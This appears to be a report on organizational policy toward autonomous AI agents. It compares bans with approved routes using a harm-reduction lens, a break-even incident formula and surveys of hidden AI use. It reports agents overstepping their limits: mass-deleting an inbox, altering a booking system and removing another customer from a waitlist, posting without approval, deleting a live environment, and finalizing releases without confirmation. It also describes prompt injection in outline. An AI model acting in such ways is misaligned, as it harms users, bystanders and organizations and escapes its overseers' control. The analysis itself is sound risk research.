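# Permitting or Prohibiting Autonomous AI Agents in Organizations: A Harm Reduction Analysis

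## The choice organizations face and what harm reduction means

An autonomous AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Employees can install agents on their work computers without asking anyone, and since early 2026 many organizations have had to decide whether to ban agents or offer a permitted and monitored way to run them. Harm reduction, an approach from public health, means comparing these policies by the harm that results under each, rather than by how much of the risky activity goes on.

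### The responses to OpenClaw

Many companies first faced the choice because of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own machine, where it can read email, manage a calendar, organize files and execute commands.

Companies began warning staff against using OpenClaw in late January 2026. *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*, published by Attack of the Fanboy, summarized Wired magazine's reporting on several of them. An executive at Meta told a team that they could lose their jobs for installing OpenClaw on a regular work laptop. Jason Grad, chief executive of the technology company Massive, told employees on January 26 to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts, before any of them had installed it. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported that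 the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun notified staff of similar restrictions in early February. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices. Naver and Danggeun reportedly also blocked access.

In China, bans on OpenClaw arrived while enthusiasm for it was still growing. In March, state agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several notices included instructions to report any copies already installed. The same month, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops, and Fortune (2026) reported that local governments were offering grants to startups that built on it.

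Some firms looked for a middle course between banning agents and allowing them without restrictions. Valere, a technology company that works with Johns Hopkins University among others, banned OpenClaw after an employee mentioned it internally on January 29. Its chief executive, Guy Pistone, worried that an agent on a developer's machine could reach cloud services and client data, including credit card details. The company later let its research team try the program on an old, isolated computer. The team advised letting only specific people use it and putting a password on its control panel, and warned that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked." Pistone gave a team 60 days to investigate safeguards. Jan-Joost den Brinker, the chief technology officer of another firm, bought a separate machine with no connection to company systems so that staff could test OpenClaw there. Despite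 Grad's warning, Massive tested it on isolated cloud machines and released a product for OpenClaw agents to use.

The bans mostly covered one product on ordinary work machines, rather than agents in general. By late March, Meta's employees had an in-house tool called MyClaw with access to internal files and chat logs, according to The Next Web (2026). Edaily reported in June that Naver was expanding its use of Anthropic's Claude, a model that can work as a chatbot or as an agent. These cases illustrate the options reasonably well, but they are weak evidence of how common each option is, because they are only the ones reporters happened to cover and many are at technology companies.

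### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but with an agent, software takes over much of that decision. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a loop in which a program turns the model's output into actions, tools execute the actions, and the results go back to the model, which picks the next action. They define an agent as any software that connects to a language model, runs such a loop, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as the file system, a browser or a shell (the program that executes typed commands). This definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines that an employee wrote alone.

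The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, adds two features that matter to an employer. Agents work toward an outcome even when the user has defined it loosely, and they can keep working with little human oversight.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The result may be misleading text if the target is a chatbot, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) explains that the same attack on an agent with tools can lead to unauthorized code running, stolen data or irreversible actions. Valere's researchers give the simple example of a malicious email that instructs the agent to share files.

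The harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) points out that OpenClaw inherits the trust, and the risk, of the machine it runs on and the identities it can use. If an employee's laptop has open sessions for email, the company's code and its cloud servers, an agent on that laptop may be able to act in all of them, even if the employee only wanted a tidier inbox. A chatbot exposes roughly what the employee pastes in, while an agent exposes something closer to everything the employee can open, and may be able to change or delete it too. The same agent is therefore a much greater risk on a system administrator's laptop than on an intern's.

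AI agents can cause harm without an attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how Meta's director of AI safety watched her OpenClaw installation start mass-deleting her inbox, could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August 2026 in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another customer, who had nothing to do with the agent, off a waiting list and could not undo the change.

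Company approval doesn't remove the problem either. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, The Information reported. Another employee acted on the advice, and sensitive company and user data became visible to unauthorized employees. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone accessed the data. Posting a reply is a minor action, but a chatbot would have shown the answer only to the engineer, who could have checked it before sharing it. At Amazon Web Services, a person misconfigured an agent's permissions, and the agent deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) includes both cases. Approved agents will cause incidents too, and a fair comparison of permitting and prohibiting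 agents has to count them.

If an organization allows chatbots but bans agents, employees could also break the rule without noticing, because the two increasingly share an interface. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gives ChatGPT Agent as an example of an interface that ranges from passive question-and-answer to autonomous action on the web, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

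### The range of policies

Unapproved AI agents are a recent form of shadow IT, which is hardware, software or services that employees use without the IT department's approval. The part of shadow IT that involves AI is called shadow AI. Most shadow IT is well-intentioned, since people adopt tools to get their work done. In this report, "hidden use" means agent use that the organization has not approved and does not see.

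The second half of that definition matters especially for agents. When employees pasted text into a chatbot in a browser, network controls could at least detect the traffic. Canale and Soulis explain that agents are harder to spot because network monitoring shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, a homemade script never appears in an inventory of installed products, and a model running on the laptop itself may produce no outside traffic.

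An organization's possible responses run roughly from strict to loose, though the order is not perfect.

| Policy | What it means in practice | What the organization can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on paper | A rule forbids agents, but nothing on the machines stops them | What employees admit, and what comes out after an incident |
| Enforced ban | The rule plus technical blocking, such as a list of permitted programs outside which nothing runs | Attempts that the blocking catches |
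| Silent tolerance | Managers know or suspect that people use agents and do nothing | Very little |
| Isolated trial | A few people test an agent on a machine without company data or accounts | Most of what happens on that machine |
| Approved route | Employees may use named tools with limited access and logging, and one person is responsible | Use on the route, but not use outside it |
| Open use | Anyone may run any agent with their own full access | Whatever employees choose to mention |

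Silent tolerance and an approved route are different policies, though people tend to describe both as "allowing" agents. Under silent tolerance, the agent has all the employee's access, nobody keeps a log, and nobody is in charge of fixing what breaks. An employee whose agent nearly deleted a customer database has good reason to keep quiet. An approved route can give the agent its own account with fewer permissions, and it can lead the employee to report the near miss. If a company silently tolerates agents and then suffers a leak, the leak is weak evidence of how an approved route would have done.

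Silently tolerating agents is similar to banning them only on paper, because in both cases agents run unseen with full access. A ban on paper may deter some people from using agents, but it also gives the rest a stronger reason to hide their use.

Organizations can enforce a ban on agents to varying degrees. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents. It detected each agent in most runs. In about one scan out of three, it also detected an agent that ran only intermittently, but it missed agents inside the Linux environment that Windows offers to developers. A strict list of permitted programs would probably stop more agents, though it would inconvenience people who need unusual software. It still wouldn't stop someone from connecting a work account to an agent on a personal laptop, unless the company also restricted which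 devices can sign in.

Microsoft recommends an isolated trial for organizations that feel they must evaluate OpenClaw. Its researchers consider the program unfit for a standard workstation and would confine it to a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts that exist only for the agent, non-sensitive data, continuous monitoring and a plan to rebuild the whole setup. This seems like a sound way to learn about a tool, but it's less clear that it would reduce hidden use, because an agent with no access to an employee's real email or files can't do the work the employee wanted it for. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that more access makes these systems more interesting but also more dangerous. An approved route has to grant some real access, or employees will have little reason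 to use it.

Government advice leans toward a cautious version of that route. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). When announcing the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organizations to deploy agents incrementally, limit them to low-risk tasks, strictly control their privileges, monitor them continuously and maintain human oversight.

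An organization can also move between policies. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems in which organizations, after discovering the systems, phased them out, replaced them, or kept them under the management of the IT department or a business unit. An organization can't do any of this with a system it hasn't found, which is presumably why some of the Chinese notices asked for reports of existing installations.

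### Harm reduction

Harm reduction took its modern form in drug policy. It rose to prominence in the 1970s and 1980s as a response to hepatitis B and HIV, though its roots go back at least to clinics that supplied narcotics to dependent patients in the early 1900s. Hawk and colleagues defined it in 2017 as interventions that aim to reduce the negative effects of a behavior without necessarily ending the behavior, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management*, a collection of research excerpts.

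Needle exchange is the standard example of harm reduction. People who inject drugs can catch HIV from blood left in a shared needle, not from the drug itself. A program that hands out sterile syringes removes this route of infection even if its clients inject as often as before. Later programs, such as supervised consumption sites, went further by having trained staff present while people take drugs they have brought with them.

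The central claim of harm reduction is that use and harm can be separated. Hawk and colleagues describe a policy that targets the negative consequences of drug use rather than the use itself. This works only if some ways of doing the risky thing are safer than others and people will switch to them. The first condition seems plausible for agents. An agent that sorts invoices through an account that can read files but not delete them does the same job as one with the employee's full access, and it can destroy much less. It is harder to say whether employees will switch, and that depends on more than good engineering.

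Harm reduction is compatible with prohibition. The National Harm Reduction Coalition, an American advocacy group, includes abstinence in its range of strategies, alongside safer use and managed use. By the same logic, a ban on agents could do the least harm if employees followed it, and anyone applying harm reduction would then have to favor the ban. The approach also allows an organization to ban some uses and permit others. But it rules out counting a policy as a success merely because recorded use is lower.

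The comparison with drugs is imperfect, and the differences count both for and against permission. Much of the argument for needle exchange rests on abstinence being unrealistic for many people who use drugs. Abstinence from agents at work might be more realistic, at least where the work doesn't depend on them, because an employer has more power than a health department. It owns the laptops, controls the accounts and can dismiss people. People who inject drugs also bear a large part of the risk themselves, while an employee's agent can leak the records of customers who never agreed to the risk. This gives an employer a stronger reason to forbid the worst uses outright, though not a reason to prefer a ban that fails to stop them.

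Critics of harm reduction raise two main objections. The first is that permission increases use and makes it more careless, partly through moral hazard, where people take bigger risks because someone else bears some of the consequences. The second is that accepting a risky practice gradually lowers standards, as shortcuts that did no visible damage become normal.

Both objections are predictions, so evidence could in principle settle them. An incident here is an event in which agent use causes a loss, such as leaked data, deleted records, an outage or unauthorized access. Net incidents are all the incidents under a policy, from both approved and hidden use. The question is whether offering an approved way to use agents leads to fewer net incidents than a ban, and the answer may well depend on whether the ban is enforced. No published study appears to have counted incidents under both policies,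 so for now an answer has to combine observations of agents with research from other fields on bans and permission.

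## Comparing incidents under a ban and under permission

When an organization gives employees an approved way to use agents, some hidden use moves to it and becomes safer, which lowers net incidents. But some employees who had obeyed the ban also start using agents, which raises net incidents. Simple algebra shows how much new use an organization can accept before permission becomes worse than the ban.

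### The break-even formula

A run is one task that a person gives an agent, however many steps the agent takes. The comparison needs five quantities:

- U is the number of hidden runs a week under the ban.
- h is the incident rate of hidden runs.
- s is the incident rate of runs on the approved route.
- m is the migration share, the fraction of hidden runs that move to the approved route once it opens.
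- N is new use, the number of runs a week that happen only because the organization permits them.

Under the ban, all agent use is hidden, so the organization can expect Uh incidents a week. Under permission, mU runs move to the approved route and N new runs join them there, all at the rate s. The other (1 − m)U runs stay hidden and keep the rate h. Permission leads to fewer net incidents if

(mU + N)s + (1 − m)Uh < Uh

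The runs that stay hidden cause the same incidents under either policy, so they cancel out:

(mU + N)s < mUh

Dividing both sides by mUs and subtracting 1 gives the break-even condition:

N/(mU) < h/s − 1

The left side is the number of new runs for each run that moves from hidden to approved use. The right side depends only on how much safer the approved route is. If hidden runs cause incidents five times as often as approved ones, permission reduces incidents as long as it adds fewer than four new runs for each one that moves. If the approved route is no safer than hidden use, the right side is zero and permission can't reduce incidents.

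Tobacco research uses the same reasoning. Phillips (2009), in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers*, calculated how many people would have to take up a safer nicotine product to cancel the benefit of one smoker switching to it. If the product carries a fraction x of the risk of smoking, that number is (1 − x)/x, which equals h/s − 1 when x is s/h. Phillips, who advocates harm reduction for tobacco, puts the risk of smokeless tobacco at about 1% of the risk of smoking, so it would take 99 new users to cancel one switch. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a lower modeling estimate that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to start using snus, a smokeless tobacco, to offset one smoker who switches.

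The tobacco argument is strong partly because the size of the population limits how many new users there can be. Phillips points out that if the safer product were 5% as harmful as smoking and only 1% of the population switched, another 19% of the population would have to take it up before total risk rose. Agent runs aren't limited in this way. One employee can schedule an agent to run every hour, so new use could easily be many times larger than the use that moved to an approved route. Nobody has shown that an approved route makes agents 20 or 100 times safer, either.

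### An invented example

Suppose a company doesn't enforce its ban on agents and has 1,000 hidden runs a week. Hidden runs cause 0.5 incidents per 1,000, and approved runs would cause 0.1 per 1,000. If the company permitted agents, 70% of hidden use would move to an approved route. These numbers are invented.

| Policy | Approved runs a week | Hidden runs a week | Incidents a week |
|---|---|---|---|
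| Ban | 0 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Permission, no new use | 700 | 300 | 0.22 |
| Permission, 2,800 new runs | 3,500 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Permission, 4,300 new runs | 5,000 | 300 | 0.65 |

If permission leads to no new use, it cuts incidents by more than half compared with the ban. The two policies result in the same number of incidents when permission adds 2,800 new runs, or four for each of the 700 runs that move from hidden to approved use. At 4,300 new runs, permission results in 30% more incidents than the ban, even though an approved run is one-fifth as likely to cause an incident as a hidden one.

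A company of 500 people could easily reach 4,300 runs a week, since that is fewer than nine per person. We would need evidence to know whether permission brings in that much new use.

The last row also shows that the incident rate can fall while the number of incidents rises. Across all 5,300 runs, the company would have about 0.12 incidents per 1,000, down from 0.5 under the ban. A manager who looked only at the rate would mistakenly conclude that the policy had made the company much safer.

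### What is known about real incident rates

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a real incident rate for agents. The study covered 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. A language model identified episodes where the developer objected to something the agent had done and graded the damage. Eleven episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, or about 0.5 per 1,000 sessions. Another 1,361 involved damage that was easy to reverse, or about 66 per 1,000.

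The lower figure matches the invented h only by coincidence. The sessions come from developers who made their logs public, so they don't represent hidden use or use through a company's approved route. With a count of only eleven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1 per 1,000. The model's severity grades matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. Damage that a developer quietly repaired would not appear.

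Larger collections of serious incidents can show what goes wrong but not how often, because they don't count the runs that went fine. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), for example, catalogs 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in the wild. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

Any rate would also go out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring agents, that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They expect insurers' models of past losses to lag behind what agents are doing, and an employer's own records would lag too.

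For now, the formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to favor a policy. A manager who expects the approved route to be three times safer, and half of hidden use to move to it, should expect permission to reduce incidents only if new use stays below the original amount of hidden use. People can debate whether it will, using what they know about their own workplace.

### If the organization enforces the ban

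The example assumed an unenforced ban, but enforcement lowers U. Permission led to 0.22 incidents a week when it attracted no new use. A ban would match that rate if it left only 440 hidden runs, so a ban that blocks more than 56% of hidden use would lead to fewer incidents than permission, even if permission attracted no new use.

This comparison is a bit unfair to permission, because an organization can open an approved route and still block everything else. Let e be the fraction of hidden use that survives blocking, and suppose that blocking works equally well under both policies. The condition then becomes

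N/(mU) < e(h/s) − 1

where U is still the hidden use there would be without blocking. With e at 0.44, the break-even point in the example falls from 2,800 new runs to 840. If less than a fifth of hidden use survives, the ban wins whatever happens to new use. More generally, permission can only win if the approved route cuts the incident rate by a larger factor than blocking cuts hidden use. The case for permission therefore depends a lot on how leaky enforcement is. Surveys give some idea of how many employees break rules about AI, but not of how many agent runs they start or how many a given control would stop.

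Enforcement may also change h, and it's hard to know in which direction. The company's logs don't cover an employee who moves to a personal laptop, so a leak could go on longer. But that laptop may have fewer open sessions on company systems, so the agent could do less damage.

U may not stay constant under a weak ban either. Canale and Soulis argue that agents leave behind scripts, automations and connections to other tools that are themselves unapproved, and that some of these run agents in turn. In their mathematical model, shadow IT grows exponentially once these leftovers multiply faster than the organization retires them. They say that the model does not measure anything. If they are right, a comparison based on current hidden use makes a weak ban look better than it will prove. But approved agents can also leave unapproved tools behind unless someone checks what they build.

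### If the riskiest users stay hidden

The formula uses the same incident rate for every hidden run, but the people who move to an approved route may be the careful ones. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) describes this problem with mandatory seat belt laws, where research suggested that unsafe drivers might be the least likely to start wearing a belt.

Suppose the 300 runs that stay hidden in the example have an incident rate of 1.2 per 1,000, and the 700 that move had a rate of 0.2 per 1,000. The ban still leads to 0.5 incidents a week, but permission with no new use now leads to 0.43 rather than 0.22, because the runs that stay hidden caused most of the incidents. The break-even point drops from 2,800 new runs to 700. The h in the formula should therefore be the rate that the runs that move would have had if they had stayed hidden, which is harder to find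 than the average.

If careful employees are the first to join an approved route, it will have few incidents even if its safeguards do nothing. Comparing those incidents with the ones among people who stayed away would make the safeguards look effective when the difference came from the users' habits.

The quantities can also affect one another. The Institute of Medicine expresses total harm as the product of the harmfulness of each use, the intensity of use per user, and the number of users, and warns that making each use less harmful may attract more users. Tighter access limits on an approved route for agents lower s, but they also lower m.

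### Weighting incidents by loss

So far every incident has counted equally, whether the agent broke a test script or deleted a customer database. In the data from Tang and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the damaging episodes, 11 in all, were hard to reverse. If each of those caused 200 times as much loss as an easily reversed one (another invented number), they would account for over 60% of the total loss.

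Damage that was easy to reverse also tended to affect different things from damage that was hard to reverse. About three quarters of the easily reversed damage was to code or to the task at hand. Of the 11 cases that were hard to reverse, five affected something outside the project. In most of the 11, an agent exceeded an explicit limit on what it could do, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation. This gives reason to hope that an approved route with narrow permissions would prevent the hard-to-reverse incidents in particular, though 11 cases are too few to establish it.

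Severe damage looks much more common in collections of user reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 reports of agents harming or exposing files, and 40% of the cases with known recoverability were unrecoverable. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the coding-agent failures it examined. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a broken build, so these shares probably reflect what gets reported more than what usually happens.

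To include losses in the formula, multiply each incident rate by the average loss per incident. Write H for the average loss from a hidden incident and S for the average loss from an approved one. Permission then leads to lower expected losses if

N/(mU) < hH/(sS) − 1

In the earlier example, 4,300 new runs led to more incidents under permission than under the ban. Permission can still lose less money if approved incidents are cheaper. If a hidden incident costs $20,000 on average and an approved one costs $5,000, because logs and backups make it easier to undo, the ban loses $10,000 a week and permission loses $5,500. But if the approved agents work on important live systems and each of their incidents costs $50,000, permission loses $28,000 a week. The 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services illustrates how an official agent with badly set permissions can do more damage than most hidden ones.

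Setting the weights is difficult because the harm an action causes depends on where it happens. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. They propose estimating losses from an agent's action log and the value of the systems it could reach. Their scoring system multiplies everything else by irreversibility, so an action that only reads data cannot produce a claimable loss. This seems to understate the harm from leaks, since an agent that reads a confidential file may send its contents to an outside company that runs the model. They tested their insurance pricing on simulated customers because no claims histories for agents exist yet.

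Average losses also don't show how bad the worst case could be. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100,000, but only the $10 million loss might bankrupt the company. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits by 2025. An organization that can't survive a certain kind of incident has reason to forbid the uses that could cause it, even if permission is better on average.

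Some losses cannot be priced. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, ask what common unit could cover both battered children and burglaries, and conclude that no single measure of drug-related harm is possible. Leaked medical records and hours of downtime are also hard to compare, though less so. An organization can put a dollar figure on both, but it should keep the separate counts so that people who disagree with the figure can see what went into it.

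### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest omission is the value of the agents' work. In the example, a new approved run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident. If an incident costs $20,000, the expected loss is $2 per run. A run that saves an employee ten minutes is probably worth more than that, so a company could reasonably accept more incidents in return for the work. Xu and colleagues make the general point that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

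Caulkins and Reuter point out that if the goal of drug policy is to minimize harm after subtracting the benefits to users, a government might ignore casual drug use or even promote it. They expect that most people would leave those benefits out. Leaving out the benefits of agents would be strange, since organizations have employees and software to get work done. But subtracting the benefits from the harms hides that customers can bear the losses without sharing the benefits.

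The policies themselves also cause harm. The Institute of Medicine counts the expense and intrusiveness of enforcement among the harms of a policy. Blocking software and monitoring cost money, and employees may dislike having their work logged. Both an enforced ban and an approved route have these harms, while a ban that exists only on paper mostly avoids them.

Net incidents are still worth calculating separately, because critics of permission say it will cause more damage, and an organization can't answer them by pointing to productivity.

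### A model in which prohibition fails

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) quantifies how prohibition affects the risk from employees using personal accounts with tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for work. Bello and Hastings reviewed 24 studies and six framework documents, then built a model with five levels of governance. They concluded that prohibition leaves risk levels "close to those achieved through baseline solutions," while layers of technical controls reduce risk substantially.

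The model counts how many of seven families of security controls an organization has in place. The gap in the table is the model's measure of how much of the protection in published AI risk frameworks the organization can't enforce. The equations below give the values for the middle levels.

| Level | Policy and support for staff | Technical controls | Families active | Framework gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
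| 1. Prohibition | A ban only | None | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | Informal guidance | Limited scanning for sensitive data | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | Approved workflows, training | Adds data loss prevention and web gateways that can block AI sites | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | Named accountability, human checks | Adds monitoring of cloud traffic, checks on app settings, and identity and access management | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
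| 5. Optimized | Full integration, a culture of reporting | Adds management of cloud permissions and continuous monitoring | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

The published frameworks mostly assume that the organization owns the AI system. Bello and Hastings therefore assume that only a quarter of their coverage is enforceable when employees use personal accounts. This gives the gap at Level 1:

baseline gap = 1 − 0.25 × (risks covered on paper / all risks) ≈ 0.77

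Technical controls then close up to 90% of that gap, in proportion to T, the share of the seven families that are active:

gap = baseline gap × (1 − 0.90T)

A governance score from 1 to 5 combines three quantities:

score = 1 + 4(0.40R + 0.30C + 0.30T)

C is 1 minus the gap, and R is the average reduction in three modeled outcomes: the risk of data leaving the organization, the time to detect a problem, and the number of places open to attack. The score rises from 1.3 at Level 1 to 4.3 at Level 5.

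The verdict on prohibition comes from how Bello and Hastings set up the levels. Prohibition is Level 1, which they give no technical controls, so T is zero. They also define the baseline gap as the gap at Level 1, which is why prohibition ends up near the baseline. Blocking AI websites only becomes available at Level 3, together with approved workflows and training, so the model has no level for an enforced ban.

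If an organization keeps the ban but adds web gateways and data loss prevention, T becomes 2/7 and the gap falls from 0.77 to 0.57. With all seven families of controls, the gap is 0.08, the same as at the top level, even though the organization still forbids everything. An approved workflow with no technical controls would have a gap of 0.77, the same as the ban without controls. The equations include neither permission nor the amount of use, so the model compares having more security controls with having fewer. It can't show whether permitting a tool is better than prohibiting it.

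Bello and Hastings acknowledge much of this. They call the model directional rather than empirical, and say that control coverage rises across the levels by construction. They left approved workflows, accountability and training out of the numbers because any weights for them would have been falsely precise. Only one researcher coded the studies, and the collection was not exhaustive. They also tested the main assumptions by varying the enforceable share from 15% to 40% and changing the weights in the score. The gap ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 at Level 1 and from 0.06 to 0.09 at Level 5, but the order of the levels never changed because, as they explain, the structure of the equations guarantees it. They still describe the results as meaningful in direction and relative size, although for prohibition even the direction is an assumption.

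The paper's case studies are also mixed evidence against bans. In 2023, while Samsung allowed employees to use ChatGPT, three engineers submitted confidential material to it, including source code, within about 20 days. Samsung imposed its ban afterward, so the incident is an example of permission without adequate controls going wrong. In a 2026 case, an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank responded by blocking unapproved AI sites and tightening access to data.

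Canale and Soulis already quote the verdict on prohibition to support the statement that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. They may well be right about an unenforced ban, but the model provides no independent evidence for that, and it is even less relevant to a ban that is enforced.

As a next step, Bello and Hastings propose replacing their assumed values with ones observed in a laboratory test that uses a simulated store of company documents and scripted employees. The test could help estimate h and s, but not U, m or N, because scripted employees don't decide for themselves whether to obey a ban, move to an approved tool or start using agents once they are allowed to.

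## What shadow-IT studies show about use under a ban

The available surveys all show that many employees use AI tools at work in ways their employers forbid. But nearly all of these surveys covered chatbots rather than agents, and none measured how much use a ban prevents. The break-even formula requires that figure, because permitting agents has more benefit when a lot of hidden use continues despite the ban.

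### Surveys of use against the rules

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The workplace findings come only from respondents with jobs, who numbered more than 32,000 according to Melbourne Business School.

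Other researchers asked different people. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed cybersecurity leaders. *Chasing Shadows* (2024), a white paper from the process-management software company Software AG, reports what office workers said they would do if their employer banned AI tools. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at Australian operators of energy, water and communications networks for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*.

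| Source | Who answered, and when | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | AI users who have used it at work in ways that break policies or guidelines | 44% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | The same workers | AI users who have avoided revealing that they used it in their work | 61% |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders, March to May 2025 | Organizations that suspect, or have evidence, that employees use prohibited public AI tools | 69% |
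| Software AG | 6,000 office workers in the US, UK and Germany, September 2024 | Users of personal AI tools who would keep using them after a ban | 46% |
| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | Senior staff at 27 organizations, December 2025 to April 2026 | Organizations whose staff reported hidden AI use | 26 of 27 |

The 44% is a share of employees who use AI. Because 27% of employees never use AI at work, the figure equals about a third of all employees, including those who said they had broken a rule only rarely. The question covered any policy on AI, such as a rule against uploading customer data. Only 6% of employees said their organization bans generative AI, so most of the rule-breaking must have happened at organizations without a ban.

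The 61% who avoided revealing their use weren't necessarily breaking a rule either. People may hide permitted use because they want credit for the work. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study, which Canale and Soulis cite, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Other employees break rules without meaning to hide anything. 56% of AI users told the University of Melbourne and KPMG that they had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

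Of these sources, the same survey comes closest to testing bans, because it compares rule-breaking under different policies. Where employers ban generative AI, 67% of AI users reported breaking the rules, compared with 56% where a policy guides its use and 33% where there is no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

I would be natural to read these numbers as showing that bans backfire, but they can't show that.

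Employees can't easily break a policy that doesn't exist, so the rate of rule-breaking should be low where there is none. The percentages also leave out everyone who doesn't use AI, including anyone who stopped because of the ban. A ban could therefore double the rate while halving the number of rule-breakers. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use AI when there is no policy, and 33% of them, about 20 people, break some rule. If a ban cuts the number of users to 15 and 67% of them break the rules, there are 10 rule-breakers.

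Some evidence suggests that rules deter people. Among employees who never use AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools are not approved or allowed. They make up about 4% of all employees, which isn't small compared with the 6% who reported a ban, although some of the 4% probably work where only particular tools lack approval.

Gartner's 69% counts organizations rather than people, and it combines those that suspect prohibited use with those that have evidence of it. A company with 5,000 employees belongs in the 69% if its security chief suspects that a few of them use a forbidden chatbot, so the figure could stay high even if bans stopped nearly everyone. Gartner's widely repeated statement that more than 40% of enterprises will have incidents linked to unauthorized AI by 2030 is a forecast.

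Software AG's white paper found that 46% of workers who already use personal AI tools would refuse to give them up if their organization banned them. APMdigest's *Half of Employees Use Shadow AI* left out that qualification and reported the figure as 46% of workers. According to the white paper, 75% of office workers use AI, a little over half of those use tools their company didn't issue, and about half of that group would defy a ban, which comes to roughly a fifth of office workers.

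The question was also hypothetical. Telling a pollster that you would defy a ban is easier than defying one after an executive has threatened dismissals, as one did at Meta. If the answers are accurate, they imply that a ban would lead about half of the people who use personal tools to stop. That would be a large effect, though the people who stopped might be the ones who used AI least.

In the more recent Australian interviews, senior staff described actual use as they saw it. Some guessed that 80% or 90% of their colleagues used unapproved AI. The one organization that reported no unapproved use had blocked unapproved tools comprehensively soon after ChatGPT became popular. This supports enforced bans, but it is a single case, and its leaders could report only the use they could see. Interviewees at other organizations warned that blocking moves use to personal phones and laptops.

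Hidden use also continued after organizations introduced approved tools, most often Microsoft's Copilot. Some employees were already in the habit of using ChatGPT, and others found the approved tool less capable or harder to get. Offering approved agents would probably not end all hidden use of agents either.

None of the interviewees knew of any hidden agents. They described people chatting with AI tools to draft reports, summarize regulations or get help with code. These organizations were cautious and heavily regulated, so there may have been no hidden agents. But one interviewee said staff had been building their own AI systems for searching documents, and the organization learned of them only when the builders wanted to share them. Someone who runs an agent just to clear an inbox has no reason to share it, so the organization might not find out about it.

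Most figures on agents come from companies that sell tools for detecting them. Canale and Soulis cite one security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developers' computing environments and found that 50.8% had at least one MCP server, a connector that gives AI models access to tools. The same vendor estimates that security teams see about a third of the AI in their organizations. The vendor benefits if buyers believe they are missing a lot, and it studied developers and its own customers, who aren't typical employees. The presence of a connector shows that someone could run an agent with tools, but it doesn't show how often they do or whether anyone forbade it.

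### Estimating behavior that people conceal

People may not admit to breaking rules even in an anonymous survey, so the University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that their figures may be too low. Researchers who study sensitive topics such as drug use and corruption have developed ways to ask indirectly, so that no one's answer reveals what they did.

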